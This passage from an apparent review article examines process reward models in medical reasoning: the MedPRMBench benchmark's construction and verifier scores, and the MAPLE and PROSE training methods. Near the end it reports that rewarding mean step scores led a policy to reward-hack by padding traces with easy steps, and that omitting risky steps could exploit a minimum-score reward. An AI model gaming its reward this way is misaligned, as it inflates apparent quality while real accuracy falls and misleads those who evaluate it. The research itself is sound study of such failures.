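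The team blames the generative PRM's problems on the filter applied to its training data. The filter keeps a written check only if it agrees with the step labels, and longer traces have more steps where the two can disagree. It kept 28% of the checks for the generative PRM and 51% for the generative ORM, so the ORM had nearly twice as many training examples. To measure how the filter affected trace length, the team used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps by which trace lengths would have to change to turn the training distribution into the test distribution.

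| Traces compared with the test set | All subjects | Health | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| After filtering for the generative ORM | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| After filtering for the generative PRM | 3.08 | 0.98 | 2.04 |

The shift is only about one step in health, compared with nearly 13 in engineering, so this explanation is weaker for health. The team also tested the explanation by changing the data. A looser filter cut the overall distance from 3.08 to 2.00, but the generative PRM's accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. Replacing about 60% of the labels with new ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the discriminative PRM from 65.6% to 66.6%. The generative ORM reached 70.0%. Either the changes to the data were too small or something else accounts for most of the gap.

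### Automatic labels, exam questions and other uses of a step score

In mathematics, however, Lee and colleagues trained on human step labels, and the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as it had for Lightman and colleagues. Moving from mathematics to the 14 subjects changed both the subject and the source of the labels, so either could explain the lost advantage. VersaPRM's labeller was given the answer and instructed to reject any step that contradicted it. Such labels partly repeat the outcome, so a PRM trained on them may learn little that an ORM doesn't. Training on step labels helped a great deal in the clinical-note project, where the team knew where every error had been inserted.

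*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve automatic labels, so far only in mathematics. A judge checks each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and each step gets the majority label. These labels matched the team's own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. PRMs trained on them detected errors slightly better than PRMs trained on labels from a judge that had seen the answer (F1 of 67.5 against 66.4). The team attributes this difference to a judge that has seen the answer grading steps by where they lead, which is also a risk with Med-PRM's judge. Zeng and colleagues' labeller failed without the answer, but it was an older model working alone, and labelling medical solutions may depend more on having the answer than labelling mathematical ones.

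The reliance on exam questions is a second limit. In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues warn that results from tasks with checkable answers may not apply to open-ended writing.

Step scores have uses besides choosing an answer. The experiment didn't test whether any of the four types could point a clinician to the faulty step in a medical trace. Step scores can also be used in training, where again the PRM that finds errors best isn't always the most useful. Rahman and colleagues used two PRMs as rewards for a mathematics model. The one that gave verdicts on the steps without explanation was better at finding errors, but the one that wrote out its reasons produced the stronger policy, with an average accuracy of 47.4% against 44.1%. Rewarding correct final answers gave 43.9%.

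Papers from 2026 differ on how well PRMs work outside the subject they were trained on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, found that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming as PRMs made for it, perhaps because programming is closer to mathematics than health or law is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, accept that PRMs transfer poorly and train theirs to judge whether each step follows coherently from the others, instead of checking knowledge of the subject. In medicine, this approach would miss errors like the invented TSH result, which fits perfectly with the steps around it. Neither paper establishes whether the ORM would keep its lead if the medical labels were better. Testing that requires physician-checked step labels, which MedPRMBench has.

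## MedPRMBench and how well verifiers find clinical errors

MedPRMBench directly tests how well verifiers judge reasoning steps. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba published it in April 2026 and later revised it. Each of its 6,500 questions comes with one correct reasoning trace and one flawed version of that trace, for a total of 13,000 traces and 113,910 labelled steps. A verifier reads the question and a trace, marks every step as correct or wrong, and is scored only on those marks. The team prepared another 6,870 questions in the same way for training.

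### From exam question to flawed trace

MedPRMBench draws its questions from seven public collections: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, the medical part of MMLU, the exam sets MedExpQA and MedXpertQA, and the patient cases in MedCaseReasoning. Of about 226,000 candidate questions, it includes only those that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in at most four of eight attempts.

MedCaseReasoning supplies 57% of the test questions, along with reasoning written by experts. For the rest, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 took turns writing a trace until one reached the right answer.

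The team then converted each model-written trace into an evidence graph. Three models broke the trace into short statements that link one clinical fact to another, and a program kept the statements that at least two models had produced. The program then looked for the fact closest to the correct answer and kept everything connected to it. For a question about which structure breaks most often when a shoulder dislocates backwards, the models produced 36 statements and the program kept 10, which lead from the position of the arm to the fracture. Turning the graph back into text gives finer steps. In the first version of the paper, traces averaged 9.3 steps with the graph and 4.3 without it.

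The graph also helps to decide where an error would do most damage. Each fact $v$ gets a score

$$\text{criticality}(v) = 0.4\,B(v) + \frac{0.35}{d(v)} + 0.25\,\frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)}$$

where $B(v)$ measures how often $v$ lies on the shortest path between two other facts, $d(v)$ is its distance from the conclusion and $\deg(v)$ is its number of links. Errors go preferably into steps with high scores.

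To insert an error, a language model receives the correct trace, a type of error, a suggested place and two worked examples. It rewrites the trace and reports which steps it changed. Because such reports are unreliable, a program compares the two texts and marks every new or reworded step as an error. This comparison reliably identifies the changed steps, but physicians had to judge whether a change made a step medically wrong.

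### The errors that matter most to patients

Wang and colleagues inserted four types of error into clinical notes. MedPRMBench has 14, and half of them concern mistakes that could easily harm a patient:

| Type | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Missed safety check | Dismissing anaphylaxis in a man whose rash appears with heat and sweating |
| Missing prerequisite | Ordering a contrast scan without a recent kidney test |
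| Invented information | Citing a tooth fragment on an X-ray that the case never describes |
| Confident contradiction of the case | Calling the electrolytes normal when potassium is 5.8 mmol/L |
| Knowledge that doesn't fit the patient | Giving a child an adult dose |
| Differential diagnosis too narrow | Considering only a heart problem in acute chest pain |
| Calculation error | Converting 3.5 mm to 3.5 cm |

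The other seven are wrong medical facts, contradictions between steps, confused timelines, misleading details, dismissal of valid alternatives, circular arguments and redundant steps.

Invented information is the hardest type of error to catch with an answer key. In one test case, the trace correctly diagnoses a teratoma, a tumour that can contain several kinds of tissue, but relies on a tumour-marker result that isn't in the question. Doctors use such markers to tell related tumours apart, so a reader would think a test had already ruled out the alternatives.

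A missing prerequisite is harder to detect because every sentence in the trace may be true. For example, a step that orders a scan can be wrong only because nobody checked the patient's kidney function first. The verifier has to identify what should have come earlier and detect that it is missing, as a judge does when checking a clinical note for omissions.

MedPRMBench treats redundant steps as errors by convention. A step that orders an abdominal MRI for a patient with obvious appendicitis counts as wrong, even if its claims about MRI are all correct. This makes sense because unnecessary tests add cost and discomfort, but a verifier that checks only medical accuracy will accept the step and lose points.

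Each flawed trace also has a severity level, which a rule assigns from the share of steps affected and the importance of the altered step. Under this rule, 97% of the flawed test traces count as major or critical. Physicians did not rate the harm, so these levels are poor evidence of how dangerous the errors a verifier misses are.

### What 86 physicians changed

All 86 reviewers were practising physicians at top-tier Chinese hospitals. One physician judged the original reasoning and the proposed error labels, and a second physician checked the result. The second reviewers corrected 17.1% of the records. The first reviewers also found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly correct traces. Expert-written traces contained mistakes more often (17.7%) than model-written ones (5.3%), perhaps because the team had already thrown out model-written traces that reached a wrong answer.

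The agreement of 84.7% between physicians comes from 1,000 candidates, all from MedCaseReasoning, that two physicians each reviewed independently. Cohen's kappa compares this observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.847 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.69$$

The paper gives the observed agreement $p_o$ and $\kappa$, which together imply the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. The physicians achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over chance. Two physicians starting from an unmarked trace would probably agree less, because here both saw the same proposed labels and could accept them.

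The team kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a Claude model) supported it. Otherwise, the team dropped the whole candidate, which removed 1,600 of 14,981 completed annotations, or about 11%.

The rule was meant to filter out personal preferences, and the voters had instructions to reject corrections that were too strict. But it also removes cases in which the physician was right and the models shared a misconception, and these are the most important cases to include in a test of language models. Physicians needed the models' support only when they corrected the original reasoning, not when they accepted it. The voters GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also among the models tested, so the remaining labels may favor them, but Gemini still did badly, so any advantage has limits. Scoring the models on the 1,600 dropped candidates,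 with the physicians' labels, would show how much the rule affects the results.

Some faults survived the review. In the published example of invented information, two steps in the correct version of the trace read only "Standard processing applied". In another example, about a 52-year-old with a brain haemorrhage, the trace lists amyloid angiopathy, a disease of the brain's small vessels, as a possible cause, then describes it as unlikely because it typically appears after 60. This is labelled a contradiction, but many doctors would reason the same way.

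### PRMScore and the verifier that flags nearly everything

A verifier can fail by missing errors or by raising false alarms. Error recall is the share of wrong steps that it flags. A false alarm is a correct step that it flags. Song, Su and colleagues, in *PRMBench*, a test of step judgement in mathematics, combined the two kinds of failure in one number, PRMScore, and Zheng and colleagues adopted it:

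$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(F1_{\text{wrong}} + F1_{\text{correct}}), \qquad F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For $F1_{\text{wrong}}$, a true positive ($TP$) is a wrong step that the verifier flags, a false positive ($FP$) is a correct step that it flags, and a false negative ($FN$) is a wrong step that it accepts. For $F1_{\text{correct}}$, a true positive is a correct step that the verifier accepts. The calculation uses only the flawed traces.

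The open reasoning model QwQ-32B shows why both halves are necessary. It flags 85.7% of the wrong steps, more than GPT-5.4 does, but accepts only 15.9% of the correct ones. An average flawed trace has about 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 2.83 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| Correct steps | 5.30 | 1.00 | 6.3 |

$$F1_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{5.66}{5.66 + 5.30 + 0.47} \approx 0.50, \qquad F1_{\text{correct}} = \frac{2.00}{2.00 + 0.47 + 5.30} \approx 0.26$$

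The average is about 0.38, or 38 on the scale of 0 to 100. This is slightly below the reported score of 39.0 because the averages above include the training set. In the test set, 37.4% of the steps in flawed traces are wrong, and repeating the calculation with that share gives 39.0.

A verifier that accepts every step scores 38.5, and one that judges each step by a coin toss would score about 49. QwQ scores lower than the coin toss because it flags 84.1% of correct steps, almost as large a share as it flags of wrong steps.

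This doesn't mean that QwQ knows no medicine, because the output format alone seems to have turned it from a lenient verifier into one that rejects nearly everything. The first version of the paper took QwQ's verdicts from the probabilities of "+" and "−". With that method, QwQ flagged 27.1% of wrong steps, accepted 79.4% of correct ones and scored 52.4. In the revision, the model had to write out one label per step.

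### How the verifiers did

MedPRMBench tested nine models through an API: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.7. It also tested eleven smaller open models, including QwQ and the medical models HuatuoGPT-o1, UltraMedical and Meerkat. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the best verifier available now may do better than those tested.

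| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on the benchmark's own training set | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0% | 72.3% | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% | about 85% | 63.6 |
| Med-PRM | about 84% | about 40% | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

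GPT-5.4 answered 92% of MedQA questions correctly in the same study, yet it missed a fifth of the inserted errors and rejected a quarter of the correct steps. This may be partly because it was instructed to find "a clear medical or logical error" but not told that redundant steps count as errors. In traces with a redundancy error, it flagged only 60.3% of wrong steps. The trained PRM had learned from thousands of examples to count redundant steps as errors.

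The order of the leading API models is also uncertain. MedPRMBench tested four of them on a subset of 800 questions by asking for a validity score for each step, and all four scored between 79 and 81. GLM-4.7, which had scored 72.4 in the main test, matched GPT-5.4.

The team also picked out 700 questions that GPT-4o-mini had never answered correctly and whose inserted errors left the final answer unchanged. GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.8 on these, and the nine API models lost 1.5 points on average. A correct final answer therefore doesn't seem to make the models much worse at finding errors in the reasoning.

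Med-PRM, which Yun and colleagues trained on the verdicts of a judge with access to medical documents, catches most errors but rejects about 60% of correct steps. Its score of 56.1 is only seven points better than tossing a coin. The comparison is probably unfair in two ways. Med-PRM learned to score steps with retrieved passages, but Zheng and colleagues mention giving it only a question and a trace, the same input as their own PRM. They also counted a step as correct only if it scored at least 0.5. If Med-PRM's scores are uniformly too low, it can do badly on this test and still rank traces well. Even so, using the released model in this way to mark errors for a clinician would produce mostly false alarms.

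### What the trained PRM still misses

The benchmark's own PRM is Qwen3-8B, trained for a single pass over 13,740 traces. Its overall recall of 75.7% hides large differences between types of error:

| Type of error | Wrong steps of this type | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 904 | 97.5% |
| Dismissed alternatives | 691 | 96.8% |
| Misleading details | 1,034 | 95.5% |
| Redundant steps | 2,880 | 94.6% |
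| Circular arguments | 1,044 | 91.5% |
| Invented information | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Confident contradictions of the case | 1,411 | 86.3% |
| Differential diagnosis too narrow | 2,135 | 84.9% |
| Knowledge that doesn't fit the patient | 1,264 | 81.0% |
| Confused timelines | 1,882 | 73.6% |
| Contradictions between steps | 1,764 | 71.3% |
| Missed safety checks | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| Wrong medical facts | 7,248 | 67.2% |
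| Missing prerequisites | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The types of error that the PRM detects best can often be recognized from their wording. In one example, a redundant step includes the statement that the proposed test "would not materially change" the diagnosis, and a trace that dismisses alternatives describes one method as the "ONLY acceptable" one. The types it detects worst are among the most dangerous, and finding them requires medical knowledge or attention to what is absent. The PRM overlooks nearly half of the missing prerequisites and almost a third of the missed safety checks.

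A PRM's recall for a type of error also depends on whether it saw that type in training. The team trained one PRM without any questions that contained a missed safety check, and compared it with a PRM trained without an equal number of matched questions. The first PRM's recall for missed safety checks was 20.2 points lower. In the same test for other error types, the difference was 10.1 points for wrong medical facts and 7.4 for missing prerequisites. PRMScore changed by less than a point in each case, so anyone looking only at that score would probably miss the drop in recall.

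Two PRMs can also have nearly the same PRMScore but behave differently. A smaller version built on Qwen3-4B scored 86.4, flagged 83.0% of wrong steps and raised a false alarm in 6.0% of flawless traces. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 75.7% and raised a false alarm in 2.0%. Which is better depends on whether missed errors or unnecessary checks do more harm.

The 2.0% figure is surprisingly low. In flawed traces, the 8-billion PRM rejects 4.8% of correct steps. If it rejected steps at that rate everywhere and these mistakes were independent, about a third of the flawless traces would contain at least one false alarm, by the same calculation that showed why long traces were a problem in multi-domain tests. Its false alarms must therefore occur mostly in traces that also contain real errors. Perhaps an error lowers the PRM's scores for the correct steps around it, or perhaps the PRM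 scores traces differently when no model has rewritten them.

Physician review improved the training data. Across three matched pairs of training runs, leaving it out lowered PRMScore by 1.7 points and error recall by 6.6 points, and raised the share of error-free traces with a false alarm by 3.5 points. The test labels went through the same review, so some of this gain may come from learning the reviewers' conventions. In a separate run, a PRM trained only on correct traces accepted every step, as expected, and scored 38.5.

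### Between mathematics and medicine

Zeng and colleagues had found that mathematics PRMs hardly improve answer selection in biology and health. MedPRMBench shows how such PRMs score individual medical steps. The MedPRMBench team also tested its own PRM on two mathematics benchmarks.

| PRM | Training subject | MedPRMBench | PRMBench (mathematics) | ProcessBench (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
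| Benchmark's PRM, from Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 86.6 | 64.3 | 55.3 |
| Benchmark's PRM, from Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine | 87.2 | 56.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematics | 62.7 | 65.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematics | 43.3 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

The first two mathematics and medicine columns give PRMScore, while ProcessBench uses an F1 score that rewards finding the first error and accepting flawless solutions. Before testing a mathematics PRM on medicine, the team tried to reproduce the model's published ProcessBench results. Three of six PRMs failed this check, so the team withheld their medical scores.

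The mathematics PRMs miss most of the wrong steps in medical reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flags 31.7% of them, and the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels flags 4.7%. One would expect low rates from models trained to detect mathematical errors rather than clinical ones.

When a medical PRM does well on mathematics, most of the ability probably comes from its base model. On ProcessBench, the medical PRM built on Qwen3-8B matches the one trained on PRM800K within the margin of error. The version built on Llama does far worse on both mathematics tests, although it is slightly better in medicine. Training taught Qwen to use its mathematical ability to mark steps. At a threshold where both accepted about 98% of correct steps on PRMBench, untrained Qwen3-8B flagged about 8% of errors and the trained PRM flagged 24.7%. Zheng and colleagues don't attribute this gain to medical data in particular,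 and any other set of step labels might have had the same effect.

### Better at finding errors than at choosing answers

The team also used the PRM to select among sampled answers to MedQA and MedMCQA questions. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores did 0.24 to 1.10 points better than a plain vote. Taking only the answer with the highest PRM score (best-of-N) did worse than the plain vote in five of six settings.

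The first version of the paper showed the same pattern, though the details differed. Meerkat averaged 67.9% on MedQA with one answer. A plain vote over 64 answers reached 75.7%, while picking the trace with the highest PRM score reached 72.2%. That version's abstract attributes gains of 3.2 to 6.7 points to the PRM, but these are gains over a single answer. For each of the three policy models, a plain vote alone achieves at least three quarters of that gain.

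Med-PRM shows the opposite pattern, marking errors poorly on MedPRMBench but choosing better answers than a vote did in its developers' tests. The policies, documents and input formats differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the reversed rankings that Zhang and colleagues found in mathematics. It is therefore unwise to choose a verifier for improving exam scores by its PRMScore, or one for finding errors by its effect on exam scores.

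### Inserted errors and natural ones

A high score on MedPRMBench shows that a PRM finds errors that language models were asked to insert. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that natural errors may differ. They ran two checks that give some idea of how much the PRM might rely on traces of the insertion process.

One check tested a simple classifier on individual steps, without the question or the rest of the trace. It used only the words in each step, giving more weight to rare ones. The team matched wrong and correct steps by source, position and length so that those features couldn't help tell them apart. The classifier still scored 67.6, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main test, though on a different selection of steps. A single word can legitimately reveal a wrong fact, but counting words can't establish whether a claim is true of a patient.

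The other check had a more troubling result for medical use. It replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same collection and kept the trace. Most of the formerly correct steps should then be wrong, because they discuss a different patient from the one in the question, but the PRM changed its verdict on only about 3% of steps. Even for steps that had applied knowledge to the wrong kind of patient, where the verdict should depend on the patient's details, it kept 96.6% of its verdicts.

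In the thyroid example, "TSH is 14 mIU/L" is a correct step if the question reports that value and a fabrication if it doesn't. A PRM that mostly ignores the question has to judge the step by its wording. One clue may be the word "reportedly", which appears with both an invented X-ray finding and an invented blood test in the published examples. A model that fabricates a result without being told to is less likely to add that word. The 86.4% recall for invented information may therefore be much higher than the recall on natural traces.

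The PRM's 11-point lead over GPT-5.4 is also inflated because the same prompts, rewriting models and labelling rules produced its training and test sets, while the other verifiers saw none of this material. The PRM agrees with the released labels on about 88% of steps in flawed traces, whereas two physicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. The released labels had passed a second check and were probably less noisy than the physicians' first judgements, but the comparison still makes it unlikely that medical insight alone explains the PRM's score. The PRM isn't simply recognising text from a language model, though, because it finds 69.1% of errors in traces that models wrote from the start and 81.3% in expert-written ones.

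Natural traces probably also contain fewer errors than the 37.4% of steps in the benchmark's flawed traces. Suppose that only 5% of steps are wrong and that each verifier's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same:

| Verifier | Flags that are right, with 37.4% of steps wrong | Flags that are right, with 5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's PRM | 90% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 14% |
| Med-PRM | 46% | 7% |

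In the second situation, about one in seven of GPT-5.4's flags would point to a real error. For the PRM, the share would probably be above 45%, because it raises so few false alarms in flawless traces, provided that this low false-alarm rate also carries over to natural text.

To settle these doubts, physicians would need to label every step of traces that models wrote without being told to make mistakes. Yun and colleagues collected such labels to check their judge, but only for 180 steps from six questions.

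## MAPLE and training on questions without answers

Most questions that come up in a clinic have no answer key, and paying experts to write one is expensive. MAPLE, which Fan, Pu and colleagues presented in March 2026, trains a policy model on such questions. For each question, Med-PRM helps choose one of the policy's own answers, and the policy then learns to give that answer. This PRM was trained on step labels from a judge that reads medical documents.

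### The majority answer as the key

MAPLE changes one part of test-time reinforcement learning, a method that *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for mathematics. In that method, the model trains on the test questions without their answers. It writes many traces for each question, and a program treats the most frequent final answer as correct. A trace gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

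On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers to such problems usually differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 204 and five traces answer 113, 113, 80, 45 and 310. The key becomes 113, so two traces get a reward they shouldn't. The other three get 0, as they would have with the true key.

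Multiple-choice questions offer much less of this protection, because wrong traces can end in only a few different answers. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, six models gained between 9.0 and 32.5 points on one set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam, the change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9.

GPQA also covers different subjects, so Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the answer format in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, a follow-up to MAPLE. They trained the same model on the same mathematics problems, once with free-form answers and once with four options. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose and then collapsed. The share of correct rewards exceeded the share of correct keys by 0.246 with free-form answers and by only 0.001 with options.

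### When the traces share a mistake

Sampling more traces doesn't help if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the chance that one trace is right, and let $V_m$ be the chance that $m$ traces produce a different majority from an unlimited number of traces. Then

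$$P(\text{wrong key}) = \begin{cases} V_m & \text{if } \rho > \tfrac12 \\ 1 - V_m & \text{if } \rho < \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V_m \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

As $m$ grows, $V_m$ shrinks towards 0, so the key becomes almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. A model with 40% accuracy produces a wrong key 68% of the time with five traces and about 95% of the time with 65.

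Training then makes the mistake more common. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer increases its share of the traces, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If a policy tends to attribute tiredness to depression, training on the thyroid patient would strengthen that tendency. The policy would appear more confident as its traces increasingly agreed, and the Wang group concludes that such an error generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

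A wrong answer key for one question may still do little harm, because each update combines many questions, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In one batch of mathematics problems, 76 had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76. Errors cancel only if they differ from question to question. A medical model that has learned an outdated treatment would repeat the error on every question about that treatment.

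Direct evidence that majority-based training harms medical models is mixed. *Med-Evo* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this training on two models with three sets of questions about medical images. In three of the six combinations, accuracy on closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, fell below the untrained model's. But judging by the percentages, the losses were only one, one and six questions. Med-Evo's own method instead treats the answer closest in meaning to the average of all the answers as correct. This helps when correct answers differ in wording, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

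### How MAPLE chooses the key

MAPLE supplies the outside supervision by weighting the vote:

1. The policy writes several traces for a question.
2. Med-PRM scores every step, and each trace $j$ keeps only its lowest score, $m_j$.
3. A sigmoid function turns that score into a weight between 0 and 1.
4. A program adds up the weights behind each answer, and the answer with the highest total becomes the key.
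5. Traces that match the key earn 1, the others earn 0, and GRPO updates the policy.

In symbols, with $a_j$ for the answer of trace $j$ and $R_j$ for its reward,

$$w_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_j}}, \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_j \mathbb{1}[a_j = a]\, w_j, \qquad R_j = \mathbb{1}[a_j = \hat{a}]$$

Suppose the policy generates five traces for the thyroid patient. Each score here is a raw score, calculated as the logit for "+" minus the logit for "−".

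| Trace | Answer | Lowest step score | Weight | Advantage with a plain vote | Advantage with the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depression | −1.0 | 0.27 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Depression | −1.5 | 0.18 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Depression | −2.0 | 0.12 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Hypothyroidism | 2.0 | 0.88 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| 5 | Hypothyroidism | 1.0 | 0.73 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

Depression wins the plain vote three to two, so training on that result would reinforce the wrong diagnosis. When the votes are weighted, hypothyroidism wins 1.61 to 0.57, and every advantage changes sign.

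Applying the sigmoid to scores that already lie between 0 and 1 would give every trace a weight between 0.50 and 0.73. Two strong traces would total at most 1.46 and three weak ones at least 1.50, so two could never outvote three.

The reward depends only on whether a trace's answer matches the key. Suppose a sixth trace reaches hypothyroidism through the invented TSH result, and Med-PRM gives that step −2.0. The trace adds only 0.12 to the vote but receives the full reward of 1. Three of the six traces match the key, so the sixth trace's advantage is +1.00, the same as trace 4's. MAPLE therefore uses step scores to get better answer keys but still trains on the outcome.

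### A lead of four questions

On MedQA, MAPLE scored 73.02%. Fan and colleagues compared it with majority-based training and with using Med-PRM to select among the untrained policy's answers.

| Method | MedQA accuracy | Correct answers out of 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the majority answer | 69.84% | 88 |
| Selection with Med-PRM, no training | 71.43% | 90 |
| MAPLE | 73.02% | 92 |

The right-hand column is an inference from the percentages. If each method gives one final answer per question, the smallest test sets that fit all three figures have 63 and 126 questions. MedQA's full test set of 1,273 questions doesn't fit, because one of the figures falls between 929 correct answers (72.98%) and 930 (73.06%). A set of 126 questions would be about a tenth of the full set.

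With 126 questions, MAPLE's accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{126}} \approx 0.040$$

or 4.0 points, which is more than its lead over either rival. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that error bars based on this formula tend to be too narrow for small test sets, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For MAPLE, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 65% to 80%.

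Comparing the methods question by question would be more precise, because all of them presumably answered the same questions. But even in the best case for MAPLE, where it correctly answered every question that majority-based training did and four more, a sign test gives p = 0.125. Its two-question lead over selection is even weaker evidence.

Fan and colleagues report that MAPLE also did better than both alternatives on the other three benchmarks, and they call the improvement significant. If MAPLE and one of the alternatives were equally good, MAPLE would come out ahead on all four benchmarks about one time in 16. The consistent results make a real advantage plausible but give little information about its size.

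A second version of MAPLE, which replaced Med-PRM with the PRM from MedS3, gained little. Jiang, Liao and colleagues had trained the MedS3 PRM on step labels from sampled continuations. The result is consistent with tests by Yun and colleagues, in which weighting votes by the MedS3 scores barely improved on a plain vote. If a PRM rarely changes which answer wins the vote, the policy is trained on nearly the same answers as it would be with a plain majority vote.

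### More samples, same policy

Fan and colleagues also tested best-of-N with larger numbers of samples, and accuracy levelled off and in some cases fell. In their follow-up, they note that selection can only pick from what a fixed model writes. If the model never writes a correct trace for a question, better selection can't help.

This accounts for the levelling off but not for a decline. Accuracy may decline because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong trace that the PRM overrates. Suppose 1% of traces are wrong but score higher than any correct one. A group of 16 traces would then include at least one of these 15% of the time, and a group of 64 would include one 47% of the time. The weighted vote in MAPLE is less sensitive to such a trace because a single trace can add at most 1 to an answer's total.

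### Using the step scores as the reward

In September 2026, the same team removed the key. Their new method, PROSE, uses a trace's lowest Med-PRM score as its reward, or 0 if the trace has no readable answer. Among the six thyroid traces above, the one with the invented TSH result would have an advantage of −0.86 and trace 4 would have +1.63, provided that Med-PRM gave the invented result a low score.

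Fan and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B on five-option MedQA questions. Before this training, the model averaged 63.6% with a single answer per question.

| Role of Med-PRM in training | One answer, on average | Vote over 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None: the majority answer is the key | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Chooses the key, as in MAPLE | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| Provides the reward (PROSE) | 72.4% | 74.0% |

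Letting Med-PRM choose the key added 3.7 points to the accuracy of a single answer, close to MAPLE's lead of 3.2 over majority-based training. This similarity makes the MAPLE result more believable than its small test set alone would. Using the scores as the reward added another 1.5 points for single answers and 3.0 for the vote. Fan and colleagues attribute this further gain to finer grading, since grading against a key scores all wrong traces the same. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and the paper does not give the number of questions.

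Accuracy depended heavily on how the reward combined step scores. Rewarding the lowest score raised accuracy by 8.5 points over the untrained model. Rewarding the mean led to reward hacking, with the reward approaching its maximum of 1 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. For example, adding seven easy steps that score 0.95 to a trace with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 raises its mean from 0.67 to 0.87, while its minimum stays at 0.2. A policy can also exploit the minimum by leaving out its riskiest step. The paper doesn't report whether traces became shorter or vaguer.

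PROSE also did better than selecting answers with Med-PRM. Averaged over four benchmarks, a plain vote over 16 answers from the trained Llama scored 74.9%, while the best selection method with the untrained Llama scored 70.0%. But all 32 individual accuracies reported for selection are whole percentages, unlike those for the trained models, so the team either rounded them or tested selection on only 100 questions per benchmark. With the smallest policy, Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N was ahead on average, 63.3% to 61.4%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a weak policy can't produce better reasoning even when trained to, but may still occasionally write a good trace.

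MAPLE and PROSE both depend indirectly on answer keys through Med-PRM, whose judge saw the correct answers to more than 10,000 MedQA training questions. Majority-based training does not have this help. The gains do extend beyond exams like MedQA. On DDXPlus, which Med-PRM was not trained on, PROSE raised Llama's accuracy from 69.5% to 85.8%, compared with 76.1% for majority-based training.

Fan and colleagues also trained a policy only on five-option MedQA and tested it on three other datasets. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points on DDXPlus, 1.1 on MedMCQA and 9.4 on four-option MedQA. The 9.4-point gain is weak evidence of transfer, because four-option MedQA has the same questions with one wrong option removed.

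All of these results measure final answers. A PRM used as a reward can also pass its errors on to the policy. In mathematics, Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model guided training less accurately than majority votes because it gave higher scores to the same kind of response on every question. Med-PRM rejected about 60% of the correct steps in MedPRMBench, so a policy trained on its scores could learn to avoid sound reasoning that Med-PRM scores poorly. Fan and colleagues did not have physicians compare the policy's steps before and after training.

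## MRPO and FaithMed, which reward steps a language model approves

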